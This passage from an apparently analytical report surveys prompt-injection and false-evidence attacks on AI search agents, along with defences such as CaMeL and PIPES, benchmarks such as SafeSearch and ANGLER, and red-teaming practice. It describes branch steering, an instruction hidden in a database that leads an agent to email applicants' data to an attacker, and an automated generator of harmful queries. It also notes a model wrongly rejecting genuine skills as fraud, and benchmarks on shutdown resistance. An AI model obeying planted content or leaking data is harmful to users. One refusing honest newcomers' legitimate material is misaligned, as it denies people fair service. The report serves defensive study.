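| DRIFT, which removes instructions and restricts actions | 11.4% | 7.1% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

On Gemma, four of 195 attacks succeeded against PIPES, compared with 167 without a defence. PIPES did not reduce average performance on harmless tasks, but DRIFT and reviewing each action did.

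However, the tests leave out many of the lies that PIPES cannot catch. In the 135 cases involving deliveries, in-store services and travel, the researchers discarded an attack if ordinary information in the chosen field could have led to the attacker's goal. A restaurant that falsely calls its own spicy noodles mild, for example, is supplying the kind of information expected in that field. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES does not assess truth, and that a false value can pass if it comes from the expected source and conflicts with nothing more trusted. They also did not test attackers who control several parts at once, as in a synthetic consensus.

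PIPES needs one extra language model call for each tool response, and the researchers don't report how much this costs or how long it takes. Someone also has to write the descriptions for every tool. The researchers generated theirs from documentation and a few harmless examples, which is easier for a restaurant listing than for the open web. If a search for a cruise line's number returned only forum posts, PIPES might not find a more trusted source that contradicts the fake number.

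### CaMeL and control over actions

Some defences assume that hostile text will reach a model and limit what that text can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who wants to send a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the last email the user received.

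A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to open the email, find the address and send the reminder. A separate, quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns the address. The planning model never receives the email, so an instruction hidden in it cannot add a step to the program.

The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every action. If the address came from an untrusted email and the user has not approved it, the system can ask the user before sending anything.

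CaMeL's design gives a guarantee that a trained model cannot. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The paper also reports that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

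CaMeL's guarantee does not cover false answers. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that affect only the text a system produces, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. Schlichtkrull quotes them as excluding attacks with "no consequences on the data flow".

In Rivlin's search, CaMeL's planner would write a program to search for the cruise line's number, extract it and show it to the user. The system would follow those steps exactly and correctly label the number as coming from the web, but the number would still be false. CaMeL could stop the scammer's page from making an agent send out Rivlin's card details, but it could not stop Rivlin from reading them out on the phone. Asking the user for approval would not help much either if the user had only the same false page to judge by.

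False evidence can also affect actions when the plan contains a choice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains that untrusted data cannot add a new branch to a CaMeL plan but can influence which existing branch the system takes. Suppose a shopping agent's plan is to buy the cheapest kettle unless its maker has recalled it. A false recall notice would make the agent buy a different kettle while still following its plan.

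Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents' plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. In one attack, an advert that looked like a cookie notice led the agent to a malicious site. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

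*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports better protection from COBRA, which blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks by setting limits in advance on the web requests each branch may make. Such limits can keep an agent away from a malicious site, but they cannot show whether a kettle recall is real when both purchases are allowed.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In a test where each agent ran CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent put the database text into a request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as the user's and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Passing trusted instructions and untrusted data separately between agents fixed the flaw. On a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each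 agent and 0.0% with the fix.

### Honest newcomers

A new company with a good product looks much like an invented one. It is absent from the model's training data, few people have reviewed it, and most of what is online about it comes from the company itself. Any defence that treats these as signs of fraud will reject honest newcomers, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with genuine OpenClaw skills.

If fakes are rare, even an accurate check can reject more genuine products than fake ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unfamiliar products are fake, and a check catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine products. It will reject 18 fakes and 49 genuine products, so almost three-quarters of the products it rejects will be genuine.

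Journalists have rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women, and Schlichtkrull warns that a system that learns from their judgements could systematically exclude people who already struggle to be heard. Similarly, the ranking that protected Karunanidhi's memory system from false notes also hid true notes that came from outside sources.

An agent can report a claim with its source instead of either believing or discarding it. For example, it could tell the user that only the manufacturer says a supplement works, which is fair to an honest new manufacturer and useful to a cautious buyer. An agent that acts without consulting the user still has to decide whether to rely on the claim, so it needs stricter rules for payments and installations than for answers.

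### Cheap attacks and expensive checks

A company that checks sources has to spend money on every query, while an attacker only has to pay for a planted page once. Thomas Germain's false article about hot dogs took 20 minutes to write, and eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* notes that no human reviewed the claim before AI systems repeated it. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired charged $14 for 13 posts. One payment like Rivlin's $768, if the scammer kept it, would cover almost 55 such purchases.

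Defences vary widely in how much computation they add and how much they reduce task completion. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues on a small open model, Progent, which restricts an agent's actions, reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

A check is worth its cost if

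c < s × r × L.

A check is financially worthwhile if its cost per query is less than s × r × L, where s is the share of queries that would otherwise end in a loss, r is the share of those losses that the check prevents, and L is the average loss. If L is $768 and r is 90%, the check is worth up to about 0.7 cents per query when one query in 100,000 would end in a loss. It is worth up to 69 cents when one in 1,000 would, as might be true of searches for an obscure help line. Nobody has published a reliable figure for s.

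The economic argument against checking is strongest when every claim gets the same checks. Schlichtkrull suggests sorting claims first and saving the expensive checks for those that are risky or doubtful. Some checks can also serve many queries. For example, a search engine that identifies a spam page can drop it from every later result. But the company pays for the check while the user usually bears the loss, so a company may skip a check that would be worthwhile overall.

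Other measures raise the attacker's costs:

- **Rate limits** work best against attacks that need volume, such as fake clicks or comments on thousands of websites. Google's ban on automated queries also makes it harder to test many versions of a page against its live results. Neither measure does much to stop someone who needs one page on an obscure subject.
- **Reputation** matters to a company with a website it wants to keep, which may be why self-promoting lists are a promising target for enforcement. A scammer can post on a hacked university site and leave the university to deal with the penalty.
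- **Legal penalties** deter people whom investigators can identify, such as the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons. The operators of a fake call centre may be anonymous and in another country.

All three put more pressure on businesses that promote themselves too aggressively than on criminals who can abandon an account or a phone number. For a fake help line, the easiest effective check may be to compare the number with the one on the company's own website or in a vetted business directory, as the search specialists suggested after Rivlin's case. That works for an established cruise line, but it would not tell a user whether a company with a new website is real.

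## How to test a system against a hostile environment

To test a system against a hostile environment, the tester asks what an honest person would ask and alters the material the system reads. In the notation A(q, e), this varies e. A test built on hostile prompts varies q instead, with the tester playing a dishonest user.

An environment test also needs a run with nothing altered, for comparison. If an agent recommends a particular antivirus program when its search results include a planted page, the tester can't tell whether the page was the reason without asking the same question with the original results. A test with a hostile prompt often needs no such comparison, because the prompt asks for something no answer should contain, such as instructions for a weapon.

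A single comparison can mislead because a model's output varies from run to run. *DIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, runs each task ten times with planted content and ten times without it, using matched random seeds. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) stores the model's replies and reuses them whenever the input is identical, so two runs can differ only after the first planted page appears.

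### SafeSearch

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks. The table shows the attacks' average success rate against 17 models in the simplest of three agent designs.

| Risk | Typical question | What the planted page should cause | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Which antivirus program is best? | Praise for one product regardless of its quality | 65.3% |
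| Bias | Which group commits the most crime? | An answer that reinforces a stereotype | 62.3% |
| Harmful output | How do I make a pesticide at home? | Dangerous advice | 58.8% |
| Planted instruction | Which tax credits apply to electric cars? | Insertion of text that the page orders | 55.3% |
| Misinformation | Does a new migraine drug damage the liver? | Repetition of a false claim | 72.9% |

A language model, o4-mini, writes each case in three steps:

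1. It imagines a realistic situation in which someone would ask a search agent a question and the risk could arise.
2. It chooses the bad outcome and the kind of website that could lead to it. The events on the website happen after the tested models' training data ends, so the models cannot simply rely on memory.
3. It writes guidelines for the fake page and a checklist for judging the answer.

The researchers then try each case on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and keep it only if the model produces the bad outcome with the planted page but not without it. Of 2,590 candidate cases, 300 passed. Almost a third of the advertising cases passed, but fewer than 7% of those on harmful output and planted instructions did.

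This filter removes cases that could never work, but it also raises the scores, because every remaining case has already fooled one model. The scores depend heavily on which model that is. In a separate experiment on advertising, attacks succeeded against o4-mini 49.7% of the time on cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B, and 86.4% of the time on cases that had also fooled GPT-5-mini.

The test software fetches the top five Google results for the agent's search and adds one fake page at the end of the list. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the page and dates it to fit the day of the test. For a given case, every agent gets the same fake page in its first search and only real results in later searches.

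Dong and colleagues tested attacks on three agent designs. The simplest searches once for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. The tool-calling design lets the model choose its own searches, up to three. The deep-research design splits the question into parts and searches in several rounds. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time in the simplest design, 77.8% with tool calling and 57.4% with deep research. The lowest rate for any combination of model and design was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling. Without the fake page, only 0.81% of answers showed the bad outcome, so the planted pages caused nearly all the failures.

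Deep-research agents did better largely because they searched more. When the tool-calling version of GPT-4.1-mini could choose how many searches to run, it failed about 74% of the time, whether the limit was three or nine. When it had to run all nine, it failed 36.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% for a deep-research agent that also had to run nine. Extra searches may help less in practice, because a real planted page could appear again in later results.

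The high rate for misinformation fits other evidence that models resist orders better than false claims. But some of the questions in that group are about drugs that appear to be invented, such as "Neurozap". Real search results would contain nothing about them, so the high rate is probably due to this data void as well as the kind of attack.

### Reminders and filters

Dong and colleagues also tested two simple defences. A reminder in the prompt that some websites are unreliable made little difference. A filter, in which GPT-4.1-mini checked the search results before the agent received them, caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and cut the attack success rate by roughly half.

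The same model therefore recognised many pages as unreliable when its only task was to check them, yet accepted such pages when it had to answer a question. The researchers call this a knowledge-action gap. They had not tried to disguise the pages, and a manual review found that this explained most of the filter's catches, so a careful attacker would probably get more pages past it.

The finding on reminders comes from 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer caution prompt on ten newer models, using web pages that promoted fake brands. With the most elaborate pages, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed a fake brand in 51.6% of runs without the prompt and 33.3% with it. The prompt lowered Kimi-K3's rate from 35.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%.

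### Looking for harmful pages that already exist

*When Search Goes Wrong* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CREST-Search, a program that writes innocent-looking queries to make a chatbot cite harmful pages already online. It covers harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The queries use loaded keywords, exaggeration or role play. To build training examples, the researchers had one model revise unsuccessful queries for up to ten rounds, then trained another model on the queries that worked.

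The researchers tried 1,500 queries on four search models from OpenAI and Google. Harmful content appeared in the answer or the cited pages for 80.5% of the queries, compared with 11.6% for the best of four existing sets of hostile prompts. In 74.7% of the cases with harmful content, it appeared only in the cited pages, so a tester who reads the answers without opening the sources would miss it.

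The program is trained to find wording that works, so the 80.5% figure does not describe what happens to ordinary users. Automatic detectors also classified 23.6% of the queries themselves as toxic, so not all of them look innocent.

CREST-Search tests whether a real search engine will deliver a bad page, while SafeSearch assumes it will. But CREST-Search's detectors only detect abusive content, so they would miss a page with a fake airline help line. A citation to a hateful page also doesn't show that anyone planted the page to influence an AI system.

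### User-level and environment-level attacks on the same tasks

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, compared user-level and environment-level attacks on simulated versions of nine websites, including GitHub, Slack and Walmart. In a user-level attack, they added a hostile order to the user's request. In an environment-level attack, they left the request unchanged and put the order in ordinary page content, a pop-up, a warning banner or an advert. An attack succeeded if the website ended up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with an unauthorised message sent.

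ANGLER is an automated attacker that learns from earlier runs, especially near misses. Its attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 15.2% for attacks chosen at random. The advantage is less certain for individual models. On Qwen3-VL, ANGLER's attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random attacks, but two repeat runs of ANGLER gave 12.1% and 11.0%.

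The attacks also disrupted the users' own tasks. Agents completed 61.9% of these tasks with no attack and 44.4% under ANGLER, and the attack success rate does not measure this drop.

| Model | Order in the user's request | Order on the website, by type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 29.3–42.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.8% | 29.6–38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.3–24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.8% | 0–2.3% |
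| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.5% | 0–0.5% |

A model's score on user-level attacks poorly predicted its score on environment-level ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 when the instruction was in the user's request, but much better when it was on the website. (The paper reports Sonnet 5.5's user-level rate as both 32.9% and 39.8%, but either figure is higher than Sonnet 4.5's.) This is partly expected, because developers train models to do what the user's message asks. The environment-level attacks were all planted instructions, so the newest models' low rates do not measure their resistance to false evidence.

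An earlier benchmark, *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite pattern in nine older agents tested on six websites. Pop-ups succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, while instructions added to the user's request succeeded in 3% to 63%. Whether the environment or the user's request looks more dangerous evidently depends on the models and on how testers build the attacks.

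### Simulations and live trials

SafeSearch's fake pages never go online. Testers can instead publish false pages and wait for AI systems to find them, as Germain did with his hot-dog article and Liu and colleagues did with their invented concept. This tests the whole path from publication to answer, and it also works on commercial products, whose search tools outsiders cannot alter.

But a live trial may mislead people outside the test. Other users can find the pages or receive their claims in an AI system's answer, and this may continue for a while after the pages are deleted. Dong and colleagues decided against live attacks partly for this reason. Pushing a page up the rankings would also have required search spammers' methods.

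Researchers can limit the harm of a live trial by inventing a subject that nobody would otherwise look up. But an invented subject is a data void, with no other sources to compete with the planted text, so placement is easy. A false article about a real medicine would better test placement on a contested subject, but it could hurt someone. The safest live trials therefore tend to measure the easiest attacks.

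Testers can also study the web as it is. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 top Google results for 1,000 plausible questions, and GPT-4.1 classed 4.3% of them as probable content farms, sites that mass-produce shallow articles to attract search traffic. In another experiment, giving Qwen3-8B access to Google changed its yes-or-no answers to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky treatment. Such studies put nothing false online, but they reveal little about rare attacks, because an agent that encounters no planted instructions in 1,000 searches might still obey the first one it encounters.

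One compromise is to test agents on a closed, artificial web. Bi and colleagues gave agents a search engine covering 72,039 real pages and added 770 false ones. The search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so the agents had to decide which pages to open.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* uses a smaller collection of this kind, with 360 harmless pages on 20 types of product. In one run on portable power stations, a planted page introduced a made-up performance measure. The agent, Kimi-K3, then searched for the measure, found a planted laboratory report and ranked the attacker's product first. A test that gave the agent only one false page would have missed this, because the agent found the second page through its follow-up search.

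A test on a closed web captures some of the difficulty of getting an attacker's page in front of the system, but its rates apply only to that web's own search engine. They don't measure how often the same pages would get past Google's spam filters and outrank everything else on the web.

### From a test score to a rate of harm

To estimate how often an attack would reach its goal in use, a tester has to include the steps before adoption, which Chang and colleagues found missing from many tests:

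P(harm) = P(placed) × P(read | placed) × P(adopted | read)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(read | placed) is the chance that the agent reads a planted page once the page is among its search results. Harm here means that the user receives the answer the attacker wanted, whether or not the user loses money.

Suppose that an attacker gets a page into the results for 10% of queries, that the agent reads it in 60% of those cases, and that it adopts the claim in 30% of the cases in which it reads the page. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones:

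0.10 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.018

The attack reaches its goal in 1.8% of queries, which is the risk to users. A benchmark that puts the page directly into the model's input would report 30%, almost 17 times as much, but that figure measures the model's susceptibility. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction and do not present their own results as an estimate of how often deployed systems fail.

At a rate of 1.8%, a million queries would produce 18,000 manipulated answers. If placement succeeded for one query in 1,000 instead of one in ten, there would still be 180.

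A test of the whole path could easily miss a rate that low. If 180 answers per million were manipulated, a tester who ran 300 queries would have about a 95% chance of finding none. Even at a rate of 1%, the tester would find none about 5% of the time. So it is often better to measure each step separately, under conditions in which failures are common enough to count.

The separate rates have to come from the same kinds of query, though. Suppose that half of all queries are obscure, with placement at 19% and adoption at 50%, and half are popular, with placement at 1% and adoption at 10%. The simple averages are 10% and 30%, as before, and the agent still reads 60% of the placed pages. But the combined rate is now

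½ × (0.19 × 0.60 × 0.50) + ½ × (0.01 × 0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9% instead of 1.8%. Multiplying averages understates the risk when the subjects on which placement is easiest are also those on which the model is easiest to persuade. Data voids probably have both properties.

Pulipaka and colleagues apply a similar calculation to false memories, multiplying the rates at which the memories are saved, retrieved and used. Attempts that fail at the start still count in the total as zeros, since leaving them out would make the attack look more successful than it is.

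### Deciding what counts as a success

Testers have to decide how to count answers that only partly favour the attacker. Bi and colleagues count any positive recommendation of a fake brand, including a weak one such as "worth considering". A team that counted only first-place recommendations would report a lower attack success rate from the same answers.

Partial success matters for actions too, because an agent that clicks and then gives up may already have opened a malicious page. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents clicked on the planted pop-up in 52.4% of runs, but the attacker's goal was complete at the end of only 17.1%. Reporting both figures is therefore useful. The WASP benchmark also measures partial progress and completion separately, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026).

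Many questions have no single right answer. For tasks with a fixed list of options, *DIBench* defines a set of acceptable choices. It can then distinguish an agent that picks the attacker's item from one that picks another bad item out of confusion, and it records a failure to choose separately. An open question about the best antivirus program has no such list, so SafeSearch's checklist covers only the outcome the page was written to produce, such as naming the promoted program as the best without mentioning independent tests that contradict its claims.

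*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) reran 60 cases on unaltered websites, three times each, to check for failures that occur without an attack. One of its two failure rates was 16 to 27 percentage points higher under attack, depending on the agent and model.

Researchers usually have another language model judge written answers, because reading thousands of them takes too long. In SafeSearch, one researcher took about eight hours to label 200 answers and another took about five. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with one of them on 96% of the answers and with the other on 98%. That is accurate enough to show that a 90% success rate is high, but a few wrong verdicts could noticeably change a rate of 4.6%.

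Alpay and Alpay don't use a judge model because it would add another component whose behaviour depends on a model. Huang and colleagues also avoid one, and check the state of the website instead. This works only if the attack changes something that software can check. It would miss an attack that makes an agent give its user a fake phone number, because no website changes.

An agent that answers from memory never sees the planted page, so counting that run as successful resistance would overstate how well the agent resists the attack. Bi and colleagues therefore calculate success rates only from runs in which the fake brand appeared in something the agent received. The excluded runs still matter, since an agent that rarely opens unfamiliar websites has some real protection. A report can distinguish avoiding planted material from resisting it by giving both the share of runs in which the agent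 encountered the material and the success rate within those runs.

Restricting the count can leave very few cases. Bi and colleagues measured how often agents that had accepted a fake brand later rejected it after checking. With the caution prompt, only 23 runs across all ten models qualified. They left GPT-5.6 Sol's recovery score blank because they could not tell from its records whether it had accepted a brand before giving its final answer.

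Usefulness ratings are a poor way to detect false rejection. In the study by Bi and colleagues, the judge that rated usefulness was not told which brands were fake. Without the caution prompt, all ten models scored higher on the poisoned web than on the clean one, with Claude Opus 4.8 rising from 1.35 to 1.69 out of 2. The judge probably rewarded false details that looked helpful.

The caution prompt lowered every model's usefulness score on the poisoned web, which the researchers describe as a trade-off for robustness. Some of that drop may have come from models correctly leaving out false material. On the clean web, the same prompt raised the score for four models, lowered it for five and left one unchanged.

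A direct test of false rejection uses genuine material that a cautious agent might mistake for a fake. Alpay and Alpay's harmless counterparts show whether a system refuses everything. In tests of product recommendations, the harmless case should use a real product as unfamiliar to the model as the invented one, because an agent that accepts a famous brand and rejects a fake may only be recognising names.

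## Does red teaming miss this class

The criticism that red teams play hostile users and ignore the environment fits early practice fairly well, but it no longer fits the testing of agents. A narrower criticism is that red teams do test the environment, but mostly with planted instructions, and neglect false evidence, recommenders and lasting effects. This is largely right about false evidence but weaker on recommenders and lasting effects.

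### From war games to prompts

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In US simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. Security specialists later used the term for teams that attack an organisation's computers, buildings and staff to find weaknesses.

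After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "red teaming" often had a narrower meaning. Majumdar and colleagues quote a definition for language models, "a process where participants interact with the LLM under test" to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. The man behind Rivlin's fake help line never interacted with the model, so a team following this definition would have had no reason to imitate him.

The US government's definition was wider. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, described red teaming as structured testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI systems. Its examples were harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. Giving out a scammer's phone number is undesirable behaviour, so the definition covers it. But the only bad actor implied by the examples is a user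 who misuses the system.

In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) quote this definition and list 16 areas that a red team might test, such as cybersecurity, medicine, bias, elections and self-harm. Most of their questions about these areas concern what the model can do or whether it would help with something harmful. Browsing appears once, under tool use, where they ask whether tools add to the model's capabilities in ways that might pose risks. This question covers what the model could do with the web, but not how a third party could use the web to mislead it. The paper also compares four kinds of access for outside testers, and mentions outside connections such as tools only for systems that the company has already released.

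Even so, OpenAI did not limit its testers to playing hostile users. Ahmad and colleagues recommend asking of each area "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", which allows for a third party. In one of their examples, which involved no adversary, testers found that GPT-4o sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. They also call their list illustrative. The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI emphasized in 2024, but it does not show that the company ruled out attacks through the environment.

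### Where agent benchmarks put the attacker

Benchmarks for agents, by contrast, more often test pressure from the environment than harmful requests from users. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 by where the pressure to misbehave comes from. In 13 of them it comes from the environment, for example from a web page or an email. It comes from other agents in nine, from the task or its incentives in eight, from the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, in six, and from a user who asks for something harmful in only four.

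Li and colleagues argue instead that the field focuses too much on testing agents under outside pressure and too little on what they do wrong without it.

The count of 13 is approximate because each benchmark has only one label. MobileSafetyBench counts as user-directed, although it includes 50 scenarios with planted instructions. MINJA counts as environmental, although its attacker plants false memories by sending the agent ordinary queries. SafeToolBench also counts as environmental, but it uses 1,200 "adversarial instructions" and checks the agent's plan before any tool runs. Counting MINJA and SafeToolBench as user-directed would still leave 11 environmental benchmarks and six user-directed ones.

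A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues left out benchmarks for chatbots that only produce text, such as ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. In these, the tester supplies a prompt and judges the reply, so there is no environment to tamper with. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks of all kinds in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only risks their designers had defined in advance, such as toxic language or jailbreaks with fixed prompts. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues did not sort the benchmarks by adversary, so their figures can't be compared directly with the count of 13 against four. Still, going by their figures, fixed prompts seem much more common in safety testing as a whole than in agent testing.

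The choice of adversary matters because a model that resists hostile users may not resist a hostile environment. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found little agreement in how the benchmarks ranked them. Kendall's W was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). On AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, GPT-5.4 had one of the two best scores and Grok 4.20 had the worst. On AgentDojo, which plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 40% of the time against Grok 4.20, the lowest rate of any model.

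That reversal is uncertain. InjecAgent also plants instructions in tool output, and its attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues treat the AgentDojo scores as real because the models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces. But a scoring mistake, such as counting successful defences as successful attacks, would affect every workplace in the same way, so the rankings would still be similar. The ANGLER tests by Huang and colleagues are better evidence that scores on user-level attacks poorly predict scores on environment-level ones.

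AI developers also test their own systems against planted instructions. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find text that gets its Atlas browser agent to carry out an adversary's task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. OpenAI also reports separate results for attacks typed into the chat and attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the typed attacks and 3.77% of the hidden ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The tests used different attacks, so the 75-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of the channel alone. Still, a red team that only typed attacks into the chat would have missed most of the problem.

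### What the environmental benchmarks plant

The narrow charge depends on what the attacker plants in those 13 benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe each one briefly, and on those descriptions they sort roughly as follows:

| What the attacker plants or alters | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, alone or alongside other attacks | 6 | AgentDojo, InjecAgent, WASP, MCP-SafetyBench, Agent Security Bench, AgentLAB |
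| False or misleading content only | 2 | PoisonedRAG, SafeRAG |
| Poisoned memories or hidden triggers | 3 | AgentPoison, BackdoorAgent, MINJA |
| Other attacks on tools or on plans to use them | 2 | SafeToolBench, RAS-Eval |

A closer look at the test cases might change how one or two of these are classified, but probably not the overall pattern. PoisonedRAG plants passages that lead a model to a chosen wrong answer. SafeRAG tests four attacks, including contradictory passages and disguised advertising, and finds retrieval systems vulnerable to all four. Both papers test systems that answer from a collection of documents, not agents that search the web. Li and colleagues class only WASP as live among the 40 benchmarks, and it plants instructions.

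Some newer tests, including SafeSearch and SearchGEO, cover false evidence in search, but neither is among the 40. Li and colleagues finished searching for benchmarks in March 2026 and the field is growing quickly, so their count will understate recent work.

Whether a benchmark catches these attacks also depends on how it defines failure. Li and colleagues classify all 13 environmental benchmarks as judging individual actions, such as whether the agent called the attacker's tool. This works for planted instructions, which usually demand an action, but it can miss a false phone number, which an agent can pass on without doing anything prohibited. The classification is loose, however, since an attack in PoisonedRAG succeeds by producing a wrong answer.

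Few of these benchmarks would detect false rejection either. Nine of the 13 measure only safety, so a system that refused every task could get a perfect score. The other four also measure how well the agent does its job. Among all 40 benchmarks, Li and colleagues found only one, MobileSafetyBench, that explicitly tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests.

The narrow charge is weaker for lasting effects, because seven of the 40 benchmarks have memory and stored state as a main subject. AgentPoison, for example, achieved an attack success rate above 80% by poisoning less than 0.1% of an agent's memory or knowledge base. In BackdoorAgent, triggers planted in memory persisted in about 78% of cases. But Li and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically measures how an agent's safety changes over extended use, and they recommend following each agent for at least ten sessions.

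None of the 40 benchmarks tests a recommender, but the survey covers only agents built on language models, so this is not evidence that nobody tests recommenders.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 22 studies whose researchers attacked agents and released code, prompts or data. The studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Eight list some form of prompt injection among the threats they demonstrated, and three list poisoned memory or knowledge bases. None lists manipulated search results, reviews or rankings, although a broad entry such as "adversarial tool responses" could include them.

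Seven of this review's 22 studies introduced benchmarks that are also among the 40, so the review is not independent confirmation. Baek and colleagues warn that the gaps describe the studies they selected, not the whole field. They required public materials and excluded work on language models that had no mechanism or consequence specific to agents. The exclusion may leave out studies of false pages that only change a chatbot's answer.

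They propose that testers distinguish three levels of success. In a model compromise, hostile content changes the model's response. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. System impact means a verifiable harmful change, such as an unauthorised payment. These levels sensibly separate bad text from real damage, but they work poorly for false evidence. The fake help line would count only as a model compromise, because the AI system only put a sentence on Rivlin's screen and the payment happened later, over the phone.

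### System cards and bug bounties

Anthropic's system card summary for Claude Sonnet 5 lists three subjects for its agent safety tests: malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations that the model carries out by itself, and resistance to planted instructions. The influence operation tests concern whether the model would run a propaganda campaign. The summary doesn't list any tests of whether someone else's campaign could change the model's answers.

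Anthropic says its standard safety evaluations for Claude Mythos 5.1 assess how the model handles requests that touch on its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. A test built around requests can show whether a model helps with fraud, but not whether it unknowingly directs an honest user to a fraudster, because nothing in that user's request is suspicious.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists planted instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that, in tests in realistic browsing and office settings, the model was less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls. These are all actions an agent takes, and they do not include giving a wrong answer based on a forged page.

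These summaries are better evidence of a company's priorities than of everything it tested. A developer could test forged pages under another heading, such as factual accuracy, or test them without publishing the results. But planted instructions now have named benchmarks, published rates and comparisons between models, so an outsider can much more easily notice if a new model does worse on them.

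The response to Dark Sourcery suggests that bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, often don't make up for what a company's own testers miss. Google treated the findings as out of scope, and OpenAI treated them as not reproducible.

Only Google can change the scope of its programme. Reviewers could address OpenAI's objection by checking how often a bad answer appears instead of trying to reproduce a single reply. If a chatbot gives out a fake number 5% of the time, a reviewer who asks the question 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing it. A bounty programme could ask for the exact question, the number of attempts, the number of bad answers and the pages cited. The bad answer could still stop appearing if the search engine drops the planted pages, so the reviewer would have to repeat the test soon after the report.

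### Why testers may overlook false evidence

One possible cause is how testers record their findings. Ahmad and colleagues say red teamers' reports commonly include pairs of prompts and model outputs, or whole conversations. OpenAI then used some of the prompts as seeds for automated tests, so anything a prompt could capture carried over into later testing. Rivlin's prompt was an ordinary request for a phone number. A reader can't see the problem from the prompt without the pages Google retrieved that day, and the same prompt may produce a correct answer a month later.

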